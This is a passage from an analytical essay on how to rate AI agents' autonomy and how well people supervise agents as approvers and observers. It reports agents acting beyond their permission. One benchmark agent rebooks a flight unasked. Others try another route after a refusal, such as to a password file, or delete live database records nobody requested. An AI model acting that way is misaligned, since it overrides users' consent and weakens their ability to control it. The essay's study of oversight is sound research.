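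The five roles help designers more than labels alone would, because each comes with required controls and a list of open questions. Feng and colleagues also recommend levels for particular kinds of work, such as L4 for tasks with many low-stakes decisions. But these recommendations are predictions about how people will perform, and the essay doesn't test them with experiments.

The roles also don't cover questions that arise when several people share a system. When planning a highly automated nuclear plant, Jamieson and Skraaning had to decide whether the crew should deal with many separate automated agents or with one that represented them all. They also had to decide whether one operator or the whole crew should communicate with the machines. They found no useful guidance in research on levels. A scale built around a single user doesn't help with the second question either.

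### More autonomy without less control

In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued that more automation need not mean less human control. He said that Sheridan and Verplank's one-dimensional list limits designers' thinking, and proposed a model with separate axes for computer automation and human control, so that a design can be high on both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the person holding it decides what to photograph and can change the settings.

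Feng and colleagues define autonomy as operating without user involvement, so more autonomy on their scale means less involvement. Shneiderman's "automation" is closer to the amount of work the machine can do, which Feng and colleagues treat separately. A very capable L2 agent, whose user can edit everything and take over at any time, would be high on both of Shneiderman's axes, automation and human control. To that extent, their scheme already allows for the designs he wants.

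A single level is less suited to an agent that works for two days without help but lets its user take over at any time. Two ratings, one for the attention the agent requires and one for the control it offers, would describe such an agent better.

The main difficulty with Shneiderman's position is that users may have a control without being able to use it. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over when necessary. After two days away from the work, the user in the example might press the takeover button and not know what to do next. The rating for control would then be high even though the user had little control in practice.

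Bradshaw and colleagues therefore argue that capable machines need to be better teammates as well as more independent. People who work with a machine must be able to see what it is doing, understand why and predict what it will do next. They add that automation rarely leaves people with less to do. Under what Woods and Hollnagel call the law of stretched systems, people use any improvement to do more work or to do it faster. If an agent stopped asking for approval so often, its user might well start running five agents at once. The user would have the same controls over each agent but less attention to give it.

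### When the user did not choose the level

All of these objections concern the relationship between a machine and the people operating it. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) criticise Feng and colleagues' scheme and similar ones for focusing on that relationship. In a workplace, the person using an AI system is often not the one who chose its level of autonomy, benefits from it or bears formal responsibility for the results.

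Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 American workers: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work an AI system organised or guided, including two crew members at a chain and a recruiting director. All had used their system regularly for at least three months. Each interview took about an hour and a half at the person's workplace, and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers labelled recurring themes in the transcripts, and a second person checked a sample of the labels. They then compared who made each decision, who could challenge it and who had to explain it. They found three roles for the AI:

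- **Assistant:** in healthcare, the AI suggested diagnoses or flagged abnormalities, and doctors made the final decision and answered for it.
- **Arbiter:** in banking, the AI approved or refused loans, and employees had to explain its decisions to customers.
- **Manager:** in the third group, the AI assigned work or made recommendations that people were expected to follow.

The workers wanted different things from an explanation. One radiologist wanted to know when a poor scan might make the AI unreliable. Bank employees needed reasons they could pass on to customers, including what a customer might change to get a loan. One bank employee described two friends in very similar situations. The system approved one and refused the other, and the employee could only tell the refused customer "I'm sorry." A crew member wanted to know why the scheduling system always put the same colleague at the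 bar.

The bank employees remained accountable for decisions that the AI now made, which Lee and colleagues call accountability-authority asymmetry. One employee said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it." Some saw cases where the system seemed to ignore important facts, such as a bankruptcy caused by a natural disaster, but they had few ways to correct it.

The five roles would not capture this difference well, because two people with the same control over a system can differ greatly in how free they are to use that control. A bank employee who submits an application and can't change the answer is close to an observer (L5), but an ordinary observer doesn't have to defend the result to an angry customer. The radiologist and the recruiting director show the problem more clearly, because both can reject what the AI recommends. Rejecting a recommendation is a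 normal part of the radiologist's job, but the recruiting director has to justify any disagreement to the team and said that choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending".

The study is small, and each AI role occurred mainly in one kind of work. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the doctors' needs came from the assistant role or from medicine. The interviews took place by 2024, and the systems were decision tools for scans, loans and schedules rather than the agents that companies sell today. The findings show that one party can have authority over a decision while another is accountable for it, but not how often this happens with current agents.

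The objection is older than the study. EE World reports that Kaber's 2018 article listed the criticism that levels "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". Feng and colleagues could reply that they are advising developers, who don't control how an employer assigns blame. But they recommend L1 for work in which somebody is legally accountable, and that recommendation protects the accountable person only if that person is the operator and can disagree with the agent without serious consequences.

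Lee and colleagues suggest that, before introducing a system, organisations ask where the AI fits in the chain of decisions, who will answer for its output, and what that person will need. They also want organisations to consider who has the authority to decide this. For the two payment agents, the answers would show whether the bookkeeper must explain a wrong payment. If so, with Agent B, she would have to answer for a schedule she did not write and payments she could not stop.

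## How an agent is assigned a level

The bookkeeper's two agents count as L4 because the example specifies their controls. A real product may come with only its developer's claim, so someone has to work out its level. Researchers have described three ways to do this: running the agent with a user on standby, inspecting its code, or reading what its developer has published.

| Method | What goes in | What the evaluator does | What comes out |
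|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted evaluation | The agent, a set of tasks and a standby user | Runs the tasks with more and more help until enough of them succeed | One level from L1 to L5 |
| Code inspection | The source code | Looks up the settings that limit the agent or bring in a user | Five separate grades |
| Coding from documents | Public documentation and demonstrations | Compares the product's description with the five roles | A level or a range of levels |

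### Assisted evaluation

Most tests of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, according to Lassiter and Bent. Since Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as separate from capability, they suggest an assisted evaluation instead, in which a user stands by while the agent works. The user can be a person or an AI model. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a success threshold, T, and then proceeds as follows:

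1. Run the agent on the tasks without any help. If its success rate reaches T, the agent is L5.
2. If it falls short, run the tasks again with a user who acts as an approver, for example by allowing or refusing actions. The user records every exchange, in a diary or an automatic log.
3. If the agent still falls short, let the user act as a consultant too. Add collaboration in the next round, and have the user direct the work as an operator in the last.
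4. Stop at the first round in which the success rate reaches T. Compare the records from that round with the characteristics of the five roles, and choose the level that fits.

A developer could use the result to decide which level to argue for in an autonomy case, and an outside body could use it to check the developer's claim.

The full procedure takes a lot of work, because an L1 agent needs all five rounds. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks that Feng and colleagues mention, five rounds would require 1,845 runs, 1,476 of them with a user on standby. To save work, the evaluator can start at the level that seems most likely, then reduce the user's involvement after a success or increase it after a failure.

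### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, an agent completes 60% of its tasks alone, 75% with a user who gives approvals, and 85% with a user who also answers questions about expertise and preferences. Each record matches the role the user played in that round.

| Threshold T | First round to reach it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Alone, at 60% | L5 |
| 70% | With approvals, at 75% | L4 |
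| 80% | With consultation, at 85% | L3 |

The agent, its controls and its behaviour are the same in all three rows, and only the evaluator's standard differs. At a threshold of 90%, the agent would need another round, with a collaborator, and could end up at L2. Harder tasks would have the same effect as a higher threshold. A level from this test therefore means little unless the evaluator publishes T and the tasks with it. A developer who could choose both could largely determine the level.

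If the developer replaces the model with a better one that completes 82% of the tasks alone, the agent rises from L3 to L5 at T = 80%, even though the developer hasn't changed when it stops for its user. The test therefore makes an agent's level of autonomy depend on its capability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to treat separately.

### Help needed and help requested

Feng and colleagues first say that an evaluation should measure how much user involvement an agent requests, but their procedure looks for the minimum involvement the agent needs to reach T. This is a problem because an agent can need a lot of help and request none.

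Suppose T is 80% and an agent completes 40% of its tasks without ever consulting anyone. If the standby user only responds to requests, every round ends at 40% and the procedure never assigns a level. If the user steps in unasked, success may reach 80% once the user is rewriting much of the agent's work. The records will then show the user acting as a collaborator or an operator, so the agent will be rated L2 or L1. A company that installed the agent because of that rating would expect it to work closely with its user, but it would act without consulting anyone and fail at most of its tasks.

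An agent could also be rated too high. A capable agent might ask its user several questions per task but make a sensible guess when nobody answers. It could pass the first round and be rated L5, even though it often interrupts people in ordinary use.

The test works better when the surrounding program forces the agent to wait for approval. An agent that can't pay for anything without a click from its user will fail shopping tasks alone and pass them once somebody approves the payments, so L4 is the correct level.

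An agent that acts on its own can still receive a low rating. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that send email, run commands and manage files by themselves, and places them at L2 on a different scale, Mirsky's, which runs from L0 to L5. Mirsky's L3 requires an agent to recognise when a situation is beyond its competence and hand over to a person, which these agents could not do reliably. The L2 rating is correct on that scale, but it does not mean that the agents were closely supervised.

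The best evidence that agents fail to ask comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI. It uses 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Annotators created three to five gaps in each task by removing information or making it ambiguous or contradictory. One query, for instance, was supposed to count "quick pit stops" without any definition of quick. Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent had a tool for asking a simulated person questions. If a question addressed one of the gaps, the tool returned the missing information. Otherwise, it replied that the question was irrelevant.

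The table shows how often each model solved a task in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Queries, all information given | Queries, had to ask | Repairs, all information given | Repairs, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

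GPT-5.3-Codex resolved only 14% of the gaps in the database queries by asking. In an assisted evaluation with T at 80%, it would fail both alone and with a user who waited to be asked. It would pass only if the user volunteered the missing facts, so it would receive a low level. An ordinary user, however, would see an agent that rarely asks questions and gives a plausible but wrong answer.

Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could almost never solve without asking, so failure rates should be lower in ordinary work. The weakness may not last, since the models date from early 2026. When the researchers trained a smaller model by rewarding it for asking well, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

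### Experiments that come close

Nobody seems to have published a run of all five rounds. The closest is an experiment in *Magentic-UI* (2025), a paper on a Microsoft research system that plans and works on the web with its user. The researchers tested the agent on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches, files and code, first alone and then with each of two simulated users. One user was a stronger model than the agent's own, and the other was the same model but had a human-written plan for each question. Both could comment on the agent's plan, help when asked, and supply an answer if the agent produced none.

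The agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly alone, 42.6% with the stronger model as its user and 51.9% with the informed user. An assisted evaluation rates the agent and its user together, so at a threshold of 50% the agent would pass with the informed user and fail with the stronger model, even though both had the same role and controls.

The agent asked the informed user for help in only 10% of tasks. Those requests can account for at most about 10 of the 21.6 percentage points gained, so the rest presumably came from the user's comments on the plan and from the 18% of tasks in which the user supplied the final answer. An evaluator who looked only at the success rate would credit the agent with consulting its user well, even though it rarely asked for help.

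*HAS-Bench* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reversed the procedure by fixing the amount of human participation in advance and measuring how success changed. It used the five levels of the Human Agency Scale as settings in six domains, including airline bookings, coding and bargaining.

One task was to rebook a passenger onto the cheapest economy flights a day later. When fully automated, the agent asked no questions, kept the passenger in business class and changed the booking without permission. As an equal partner, it asked about the cabin and got permission before making the change, and the booking was correct. When the human led, the booking was also correct, but the exchange took 50% more turns.

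Across the benchmark, equal partnership led to success on up to 65.4% of the tasks that agents had failed alone. Giving the human a larger role than that brought smaller gains and sometimes made the results worse. The shortcut in assisted evaluation is therefore unreliable, because it depends on more help never hurting. Suppose an agent succeeds in 82% of tasks with approvals, 78% with consultation and 85% with collaboration, and T is 80%. An evaluator who starts with no user and adds help will stop at L4, while one who starts at L3 will see the agent fail, add help and stop at L2.

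A simulated standby user is cheap and consistent, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that language models are unreliable substitutes for human users when testing agents. This matters less if the agent's real users will be other AI systems.

### How the test could be repaired

The simplest fix is to stop using success to choose the level. An evaluator would keep the agent's settings as a customer would have them, then give it tasks that lack some information and involve consequential actions. The standby user would answer requests but never volunteer anything. The evaluator would record each request and its type, and each consequential action the agent took without asking. These records and the interface's controls would determine the level, and the success rate would be reported separately.

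An agent that never asks the user anything and completes 40% of its tasks would get a high autonomy level and a poor score for task completion, and both would be accurate. The evaluator would have to try the user's controls as well as read the records, because the user may have a takeover button that the agent never mentions.

Several researchers have developed measures that could go into such a test. Trinh and colleagues score the quality of an agent's questions with two fractions. Precision is the share of its questions that address a real gap, and recall is the share of the gaps that its questions resolve. They combine the two into a score called Ask-F1:

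Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The score is low if either fraction is low, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. In their example, an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four of five gaps has 80% recall but 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is only 14.5%. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, AppWorld-UL, which reports how many of the necessary questions an agent asked and how many of its questions were necessary.

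These scores measure whether an agent asks well, but not how much it must involve its user. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI agents for chemistry, proposes measuring that involvement with the mandatory human-intervention rate, which is the number of points at which a human must step in divided by the number of consequential decisions in the work. A workflow with 20 such decisions and five compulsory approvals has a rate of 0.25. The rate doesn't depend on success, but someone has to decide which decisions are consequential.

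In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Microsoft, replace the single level with a curve showing the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions, for each value of *k*. For example, an agent might complete 50% of its tasks unattended, 70% with at most one intervention and 80% when it can get human approval as often as it needs.

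In their system, a security policy outside the model determines which actions need approval, so the agent can't lower the count of approvals by failing to ask. This removes the main flaw of assisted evaluation for approvals, but not for expertise or preferences, which the policy doesn't cover. The measure also assumes that the human would approve every action in a successful run.

Counting interventions doesn't fully capture how much control a user has. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email lists ten jobs. The user can approve each job separately, or declare the email trustworthy once and let the agent do all ten. The second option reduces the count from ten to one, but the user loses the chance to refuse individual jobs.

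Other measures combine autonomy with success. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), an AI model reads the record of a task and scores the assistant's autonomy from 1 to 5. Asking essential questions doesn't lower the score, which is sensible, but an assistant that needs heavy steering and still fails gets the lowest score. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the most complex kind of task it can complete above a set success rate, which is explicitly a measure of capability.

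Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, went furthest in separating autonomy from skill. They score autonomy for each task from how much the user delegates, how much the agent consults the user, and how much the two collaborate. They tested the score in the beer distribution game, a simulated supply chain in which each company orders stock from the next. Autonomy was only weakly linked to a company's costs. More autonomy helped companies far from the customer and harmed those near it. This is some evidence that the score measures something other than skill, although a single simulated game can't establish that it measures autonomy well.

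The original test may still be useful for recommending how much autonomy to allow an agent, though it shouldn't be read as a measurement of how much autonomy the agent has. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) gives an agent one level for what it can do and another for what an organisation allows it to do, and lets the first inform the second without determining it. An assisted evaluation produces evidence about what the agent can do. If an agent reaches an acceptable success rate only when a user advises it, its owner has a good reason not to run it above L3.

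### Inspecting the code

An evaluator can assess an agent without running it, which avoids the question of whether it succeeds. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) inspected the code that connects a model to its tools and its user. They graded ten applications built with Microsoft's AutoGen toolkit on five attributes, two concerning the agent's possible impact and three concerning oversight.

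| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Prepared tools | Any code the agent writes |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | An isolated container | The internet and the computer it runs on |
| Orchestration | A fixed sequence of exchanges | A flexible sequence with a limit | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
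| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

Most grades depend on a few settings that a reader can find quickly. AutoGen, for example, has a human-input setting with the values "always", "terminate" and "never". Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy grade on this attribute, and two got the lowest. The method can still grade an agent that never asks for input and often fails, because the setting doesn't depend on performance.

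Inspecting an agent's code is cheap, can't cause harm, and can happen before anyone uses the agent. But the makers of most commercial agents don't give outsiders access to the code.

The result is a profile of five grades, and much of it describes what Feng and colleagues call agency. GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications, always consults its user, but it can run any code on an unrestricted computer with no limit on the number of exchanges. In Feng and colleagues' terms, it has high agency and probably low autonomy. Averaging the grades would hide this difference, and Cihon and colleagues don't average them.

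Three researchers graded every application, and their overall agreement score was 0.64, where 1 would be perfect. Agreement was 0.65 on the human's role but only 0.30 on actions, since developers can add their own tools or use other toolkits alongside AutoGen. Ten applications are enough to show that the method is workable, but not how well it would perform on agents built differently.

Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a preliminary step, but object that it doesn't capture how user and agent interact. For example, an agent set to "always" seeks input after every step, but its developer can also have it continue automatically if the user doesn't reply within a certain time. The user then has a right to object, as at level 6 of the 1978 list, but an absent user has no influence. An inspector who checks only the setting would give the agent the same grade with or without the time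 limit.

Some applications also contain several agents. In two of the ten, one agent interacts with a person while the others work without human input. A reviewer who finds a human role in the code therefore learns little about how much of the work that person sees.

Cihon and colleagues acknowledge a harder case, in which one agent needs approval only after trying several ways to find information and another needs it after every mouse click. They doubt that the setting alone shows which is more autonomous. Inspecting the code also won't show behavior that comes from the model, such as stopping to ask a question because its developers trained it to.

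### Coding from public documents

The method that has produced the most ratings uses public information and requires neither the agent's code nor a test. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues rated 30 products from what the developers had made public by the end of 2025. Kevin Feng, who helped create the scale, was one of the researchers, so the Index shows how one of the scale's creators would apply it but isn't an independent trial.

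The researchers began with 95 candidates and selected widely used, general-purpose products. A product also had to reach at least L2, so the Index can't show how common products below L2 are. For each selected product, they filled in 45 fields, such as its price, tools, safety tests and level of autonomy. They used documentation, websites, published papers and demonstration videos, and opened accounts to look at the interface where they could. They did not test how the agents behaved or analyse their code, even when it was public.

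Seven of the researchers divided the work by subject, with one person filling in each field for all the products. At least one colleague reviewed every entry, and an AI model with web search looked for errors. The reviewers found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries and settled them by discussion. That rate is low, but the entries include simple facts such as a company's legal name, and the rate doesn't show how closely two people would agree on a product's level if they rated it separately. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

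| Type of product | Level |
|---|---|
| Chat assistants | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | L4 to L5 |
| Business agents, while a customer designs them | L1 to L2 |
| Business agents, once in operation | L3 to L5 |

Chat assistants score low because they usually do one set of actions and then wait for the next message, though some products in the category score higher. Claude Code, for instance, is rated L1 to L4. The L1 rating is questionable because the user does the planning at that level. Staufer and colleagues compare Claude Code's plan mode to a simple chatbot, but the agent writes the plan in that mode, so L2 or L3 would fit better. Such a rating depends heavily on how one person reads a product's description, because there is no test and no detailed rule for borderline cases.

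### Three products and their ranges

**ChatGPT Agent** is rated L2 to L4, depending on the request. It can browse the web and run commands in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Staufer and colleagues point out that users type both simple questions (L1) and requests for actions on websites (L4) into the same chat window, so they may not expect a request to have real consequences. From the range alone, users can tell that some requests may have such consequences, but they can't tell which ones.

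Perplexity Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, is rated L4 to L5, the highest in the Index. After the user makes a request, the agent works by itself, and the user can't easily steer it until it finishes. Staufer and colleagues found no published safety tests of the agent and no testing by outsiders. The least evidence is therefore available for a product whose users have very little control, which is a serious weakness in any method that relies on what developers choose to publish.

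HubSpot Breeze lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. Staufer and colleagues rated it L1 to L3 while a customer designs an agent and L5 when the finished agent starts automatically, for example after a change in a database. Agents need approval by default, but customers can let automatically triggered ones run without it. The ratings are for the most capable version that a customer could readily set up, so a particular customer's agents may operate below L5.

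The two ratings for Breeze also describe different relationships. During design, an employee works with software that helps build an agent. Afterwards, the agent runs while the employee may be doing something else. It is then unclear who the user is, because a change in a database, rather than a person's request, starts the agent. The employee who set up the trigger seems the best candidate.

Another problem is that Breeze may not fit any level. L5, the top level, requires an emergency off-switch, but Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop an agent for four products, including Breeze. Breeze may have an off-switch that the public documents don't mention. If it doesn't, the employee has less control than an L5 observer, the user role with the least control on the scale.

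When an agent is assigned a range, its level can depend on the request, as with ChatGPT Agent, on the stage of the work, as with Breeze, or on a mode that the user selects, as with Claude Code. A company that wants to keep its agents at L3 or below can forbid a mode or require approvals in a template, but it can't easily stop employees from typing a request that takes ChatGPT Agent to L4. A published range would be much more useful if it came with an explanation of what moves the agent from one end to the other and who controls that.

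Comet's range may simply reflect missing information. The Index reports that most browser agents pause for risky steps such as logins and payments, which would make them L4, but it describes Comet as continuing without such approvals, which would make it L5. An evaluator with an account could test this by asking Comet to buy something inexpensive and seeing whether it stops before paying.

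## How people perform as approvers and observers

An agent's level describes what its user can or must do, but not how well people do it. An approver (L4) can prevent harm only by refusing bad actions, and an observer (L5) only by noticing trouble in time to press the off-switch. Human-factors researchers tested people in similar jobs long before AI agents existed, and in 2026 several groups published evidence about people who supervise agents.

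### Eighteen experiments on automation

In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey published a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies) of 18 experiments, including Endsley and Kaber's box game, that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the designs within each experiment, counting only statistically significant differences. They then calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the degree of automation.

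| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after the automation failed | 9 | -0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | -0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | -0.29 |

More automation usually improved results while it worked. When it failed and people had to do the job by hand, those who had been getting more help tended to do worse. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree has farther to fall. Workload and awareness changed less consistently. Workload fell in six experiments and rose in two, while awareness fell in five and rose in two.

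The trade-off was strongest in the six experiments where the automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. The correlation there was 0.68 for routine performance and -0.90 for recovery from failure, although only two of the six appear to have measured recovery. The five roles also differ in who chooses the actions. An operator (L1) chooses them and a collaborator (L2) chooses some of them, while from L3 upwards the agent chooses most or all of them. Onnasch and colleagues advise that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions if recovery from failure is a serious concern.

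Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. The failures in the recovery tests were also unlike those of most AI agents. The automation stopped working altogether, so people knew they had to take over, whereas an agent that has made a mistake often carries on as if nothing were wrong. The meta-analysis is a good reason to expect trouble at the higher levels, but it can't show how often an approver will miss a bad action.

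### How often people say yes

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of the prompts for single actions. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, but the approval rate alone doesn't show this, because most commands are probably harmless. If 97 out of 100 commands were safe, a perfectly careful user would also approve 97%.

Other habits make reflexive approval more likely. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. About 62% had at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off, so they had no approver, although the product offered that role.

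*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns against reading repeated approval as growing trust, because it may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver. In a survey of 16 people for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the usage data.

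Approval prompts can fail to show users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they don't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

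Users reject plans much more often, 39% of the time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) offers a plausible explanation. Most approval prompts show one raw command on a single line, which is the least informative form, whereas a plan gives the user something to judge. But a user may also reject a safe plan because another approach would be better, so although the 39% shows that people engage with plans, it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous one.

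Refusing an action also achieves less than an approver might expect. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that agents look for another way to do the task after a refusal. Stopping an agent from opening a file of passwords does not tell it to leave the passwords alone, so the user may have to recognise and refuse the next attempt too.

### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

To find out whether people notice a bad command, Anthropic had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

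Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

With so many testers, chance could easily put the result off by two percentage points, but not by much more. It is harder to know how well the result applies to ordinary work. The testers had no project of their own to protect, and anyone who assumed the environment was disposable had little reason to refuse. But knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% looks like fatigue or habit, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so careless testers may be overrepresented among those who saw 50 prompts.

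Anthropic published the result while arguing that Claude Code should stop asking for approval by default, so evidence that people performed poorly supported its argument. Its automated check blocked most of the same commands, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Harmful actions also get past manual approval in real projects. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. A model graded the sessions, and the rate in unflagged sessions is presumably much lower. Even if real users were three times as vigilant as the testers, they would still approve more than half of the dangerous commands they saw.

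### Approval in plain language

People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, appointments and a trip to the airport. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for its tasks. The other seven, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

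Yan compared three ways of giving permission:

| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| A model for routine actions, the participant for the rest | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own standing rules, with prompts where a rule said "ask" | 35 | 10.9 on average | 39.6% |

The participants who approved every action also let through 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they were not simply refusing everything.

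Their 59.6% isn't directly comparable with the testers' 13.6%, because the tasks were very different. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary words, including the amount of money or the recipient. There were only 18 prompts, and more than a third deserved a refusal, so refusing was a normal part of the task. The testers had to catch a single bad command among many routine ones. The unrequested actions in Yan's experiment were also milder, and some participants may have wanted the $12 travel insurance. The experiment does show that people can refuse a good share of what they didn't ask for when the prompts are few and readable.

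The second design in the table is closest to the approver role (L4), since only selected actions reach the user. Its participants did no better than those who saw every action, which suggests that fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better decisions. However, a session took about 11 minutes, too short for most people to tire of 18 prompts.

The standing rules are the most direct test of the adjustable approval conditions that L4 requires. Participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the assistant then asked about an unrequested action, they approved it two times out of three. In 56 of these cases, the participant had said before the test that the assistant should never take such an action, but approved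 it anyway in 24 of them.

Yan added some participants to the rules group after random assignment had ended, but the original sample gave a similar result. All three groups, including the one with the weakest protection, reported a high sense of control. A developer could therefore provide every control on the L4 list and still have satisfied users who approve most of the actions they never requested.

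### From approving to interrupting

People who use agents a lot tend to stop approving individual actions. In Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more of the agent's turns (the work it does between starting and stopping), about 9% compared with about 5% for new users.

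Anthropic's researchers interpret this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the researchers mention other explanations. The product asked for approval by default at the time, so the change may partly reflect people finding a setting they prefer. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more of their input. Nearly all the sessions involved software, which is unusually easy to test and review.

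The interruption rate is also a poor measure of safety, because it doesn't show whether people stopped the right actions. When Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions, about a third supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Interviews suggest that many developers barely watch their agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning while it worked. They noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Those who stepped in could not always fix the work, and one had to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again.

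These developers did most of their supervising before and after the run. They set limits, drafted plans with the agent, split large jobs into small ones and reviewed the finished code. They reviewed it more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code for serious work, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

Several of them also took shortcuts, treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, or passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Attention to plans may therefore partly replace checking the work. It is also unclear whether people who read code carefully are as careful when they approve an agent's actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied code review and permission prompts separately, although the same developer now has to handle both in one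 task.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as did the interviewers, so the practices may not be typical. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers saw little need to watch their agents because they gave them small, quick tasks. That reason does not apply when an agent works for hours.

### Reading a long record

An observer (L5) relies on the activity log to decide whether to stop the agent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin et al., 2026) describes three user studies that tested how well people read such records. Participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed when they reviewed long lists of an agent's steps. A new display designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy, according to the summary in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026). Yan's participants likewise felt in control whether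 or not they were well protected, so a developer should not judge an oversight tool by asking users how confident they feel.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* also describes a study that compared several ways to oversee agents that operate a computer. The method affected how many problematic actions people encountered more than it affected their ability to correct them. If that result holds more widely, designers can do more by preventing bad actions than by making them easier for users to see.

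In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, participants checked work the agent had already finished, and many used the browser to do the task themselves. To stop a mistake, an observer has to find it while the agent is still working, and can't redo two days of work to check it. None of these studies gave people only a log and an off-switch, so the strict observer role remains largely untested. But there is little reason to expect people to do better in that role than they do when reviewing a finished record.

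### Which roles Claude Code's users occupy

Most Claude Code users do more than an approver does, although the prompts make them look like approvers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript, classified each as planning (such as what to build and when it is finished) or execution (such as which files to change and which commands to run), and attributed it to the user or to Claude.

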